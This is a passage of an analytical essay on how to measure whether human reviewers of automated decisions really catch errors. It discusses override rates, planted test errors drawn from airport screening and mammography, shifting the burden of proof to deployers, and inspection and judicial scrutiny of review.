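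A reviewer needs all four. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case without causal power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. An inspector who checked only whether Ofqual had outside advisers would have missed their lack of power.

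Intentions are the hardest condition to observe. If the agency's reviewer caught most wrong payments but few wrong refusals, the reviewer might be protecting the budget, or wrong refusals might be harder to spot. To tell which, the inspector would have to compare wrong payments and wrong refusals that are similarly hard to spot.

People who start with good intentions can also lose motivation. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. Changes to the interface made the task more interesting but did not resolve that doubt. The study is small and did not measure how many errors the tutors missed. Still, an inspector could easily ask whether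 reviewers ever learn what happened after an override.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By this standard, a reviewer in name only is not responsible for most of the errors they approve.

### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, because the software already records which button the reviewer pressed. However, reviewers with the same override rate can correct very different numbers of errors. Suppose an AI system makes 300 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. A careful reviewer changes 200 decisions and corrects 190 errors. A careless reviewer who changes 200 at random will correct about six, because only 3 per cent of the decisions are wrong.

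| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 190 | about 6 |
| Correct decisions made wrong | 10 | about 194 |
| Catch rate | 63% | about 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 120 | about 488 |

The careless reviewer leaves more than the 300 wrong decisions the system would have made alone, but a regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell the two reviewers apart.

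A very low override rate is more informative. A reviewer who changes 30 of the 10,000 decisions can have corrected at most 30 of the 300 errors, a catch rate of 10 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, makes the same point about people who never override a machine that is known to make errors. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An inspector could then count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation.

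An overall override rate can also hide cases that nobody properly reviews. In *meaningful human involvement*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager using a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks properly at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions. The manager might still have a respectable overall rate from overriding many green scores, so an inspector should calculate the rate for red scores separately.

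The inspector could also have experts check a sample of the overrides. In a sample of 50, they would agree with about 48 of the careful reviewer's changes and one or two of the careless reviewer's. But a reviewer who corrected only the ten most obvious errors would get a perfect score, despite missing the other 290. To find missed errors, the experts would have to decide some approved cases again. The careful reviewer approves 9,800 decisions, of which 110 are wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain only five or six errors. At ten minutes a case, checking the sample would take about 83 hours.

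### Placing known errors among real cases

An inspector can test a reviewer more quickly by planting cases with known errors in the reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for luck, runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. With 160 catches out of 200 planted errors, it would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent. If several reviewers share the planted cases, the result describes the team, since each person will have seen too few for a reliable individual score.

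Airport security has used this method for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, sets out rules for software that projects images of dangerous items into X-ray images of bags. Screeners get no warning, but they learn from a message afterwards whether they caught the item. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the responsible authority must regularly check that the images are realistic.

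The method also works in medicine. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

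The researchers think the radiologists missed more cancers in their daily work because cancer is rare there, at about 0.3 per cent of cases before the study added its own. The two parts of the study also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Whatever its cause, the gap matters for testing reviewers, because a test in a special session would have put the catch rate at 88 per cent, when it was 70 per cent in ordinary work.

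Planted errors might also help keep reviewers alert, but there is less evidence for this. In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) found no convincing evidence that inserting test images into breast screening made people better at distinguishing tumours from normal tissue than having two people screen each image.

Even an accurate catch rate does not show whether the review is good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that it is hard to set a threshold for effective oversight when nobody has established what is "safe enough". Even if a law required a catch rate of 75 per cent, a reviewer who caught 40 of 50 errors would not clearly have met it, because a rate measured on so few errors is imprecise. The severity of the errors matters too. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the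 severity of harm, so a missed error that makes someone lose their home should count for more than one that delays a small payment.

### Problems with planted errors

The planted errors may differ from the ones the system makes. An agency that plants only arithmetic mistakes will learn little about how its reviewer handles a missing document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools. The best tool caught 71, and every tool missed the same seven. Litvak had made all seven by deleting information, so a test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. People may miss different errors from these tools, but the results of testing human reviewers also depend on which errors the test includes.

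For the test, the agency could use refusals that claimants had overturned on appeal, since its reviewers missed those errors in real work. Evans and colleagues did something similar by including mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before they detected a cancer. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may fail to appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. The test would then leave out the errors that affect them.

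Reviewers will take more care over planted cases if they recognise them. To prevent this, the airport rules require enough test images of whole bags that a screener should not see the same one twice within 12 months. Evans and colleagues gave their test patients fictitious names, dates of birth and reference numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. A benefits reviewer might telephone the claimant in a planted case, so someone on the test team would have to answer.

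Planting an error in a real person's claim would be wrong, because the claimant could lose money if the reviewer missed it. The agency should use invented or closed cases and make sure the results never take effect. Evans and colleagues had to block their test cases from official reports and found the process difficult to set up. Test cases also take time away from real ones. Fifty at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. Having a second team decide real cases again is slower, but if the team finds a wrong refusal, the agency can pay the claimant.

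Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An employer testing its recruiters could still plant factual errors, such as a misread qualification. It could also show them the same application under different names, which would reveal inconsistent treatment but not who deserved the job. If it used only candidates an expert panel agreed on, the test would leave out the close decisions, where a recruiter's judgement matters most.

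### Evidence before a system is used

Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would need to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can oversee it. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory studies of how members of the public use the algorithm, then study how staff like the agency's own use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

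This would reverse the usual assumption by treating review as ineffective until an agency produced evidence that it worked. The experiments and the approval process would take money and time, which a small town might not have. Delay can also harm claimants if an agency's staff make more mistakes without the algorithm than with it, because those mistakes continue while the agency prepares its case.

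An agency could turn the process into a formality by commissioning a short study with easy-to-spot errors and attaching it to a report that few councillors read. Waldman found that privacy impact assessments similarly became paper trails. The mammogram study also suggests that reviewers will perform better in the laboratory than in daily work. Green would therefore require agencies to keep monitoring their reviewers after adoption, including by checking overrides for racial disparities.

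Green also worries that some uses of algorithms may be unjust even when they are accurate, and that proof of effective review would make these uses harder to oppose. Better testing cannot remove this concern. Green wants governments to ban such uses instead of looking for better reviewers.

### Making the deployer prove that review works

A law could shift the burden of proof from the claimant to the deployer, who would have to show that its reviewers catch errors. The deployer has the files and can run tests, while the claimant usually knows about only one decision. The Amsterdam court moved toward this approach when it ruled against Uber for failing to show what its risk team had contributed.

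The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive offers a more general model. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. As Bauer explains, it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or caused the harm, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive does not cover a lost benefit, but an oversight law could similarly have courts presume that the agency's review had been ineffective if the agency could not produce a recent catch rate. The agency would then have a reason to measure the rate, since having no figure could damage its defence as much as having a low one.

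Every deployer would have to pay for testing, which would burden small firms most. A careful employer might also lose in court because it could not calculate a meaningful catch rate for recruitment. In these cases, a court could accept other evidence, such as judgements that recruiters recorded before they saw the AI's ranking. The greater danger is that vendors would sell a standard test that almost everyone passes. If courts accepted a passing score without asking which errors the test contained, they would be deferring to it just as American judges deferred to a grievance procedure.

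### Inspectors who choose the test cases

An outside inspector could choose the planted errors, decide when to use them and compare similar organisations. Regulators already recommend parts of this. The EDPS checklist includes independent audits of operators' roles and, where it would not harm anyone, regular tests with simulated anomalies. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, recommends manageable caseloads and a log of overrides and the reasons for them. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

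Regulators would need access to confidential files and specialists in benefits, credit and medicine, so they could inspect only a small share of organisations. Organisations could also object that their reviewers will learn to pass the test at the expense of other work, such as helping a claimant find a missing document. An inspector could reduce this problem by varying the errors in the test and also checking ordinary cases.

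Inspection becomes a formality when the organisation controls what the inspector sees. Facebook chose the firm that assessed its privacy programme and set the standard the programme had to meet. An agency that knew the date of an inspection could cut its reviewer's caseload to 40 for that day. The agency would find it harder to prepare for errors planted over several months, particularly if its managers did not know which cases contained them.

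### Judges who examine how review works

Krieger and colleagues advise judges not to infer anything from a structure until they have examined how well it works. They suspect that much deference comes from quick, intuitive judgement, which judges can correct only if they have the time, motivation and information. They therefore recommend training judges to recognise the problem. In a case against the benefits agency, the claimant's lawyer could ask for the reviewer's caseload, the results of past overrides and any estimate of the catch rate.

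Collecting this evidence would make lawsuits longer and more expensive, and few people can afford to spend more on a lawyer than the benefit is worth. Judges may also evaluate the evidence poorly. Krieger and colleagues say their findings undermine the assumption that courts can distinguish real compliance from cosmetic structures. They also caution enforcement agencies against urging employers to adopt formal policies without "tangible metrics" to check that the policies have an effect.

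A judge would still need to know how the agency produced its figure. A catch rate of 95 per cent could mean that the reviewer caught 19 of 20 obvious errors in a training session. If judges did not ask, they might come to state routinely in their opinions that the court had considered the test results and found them adequate. A researcher using Krieger and colleagues' method would probably record that statement as scrutiny.
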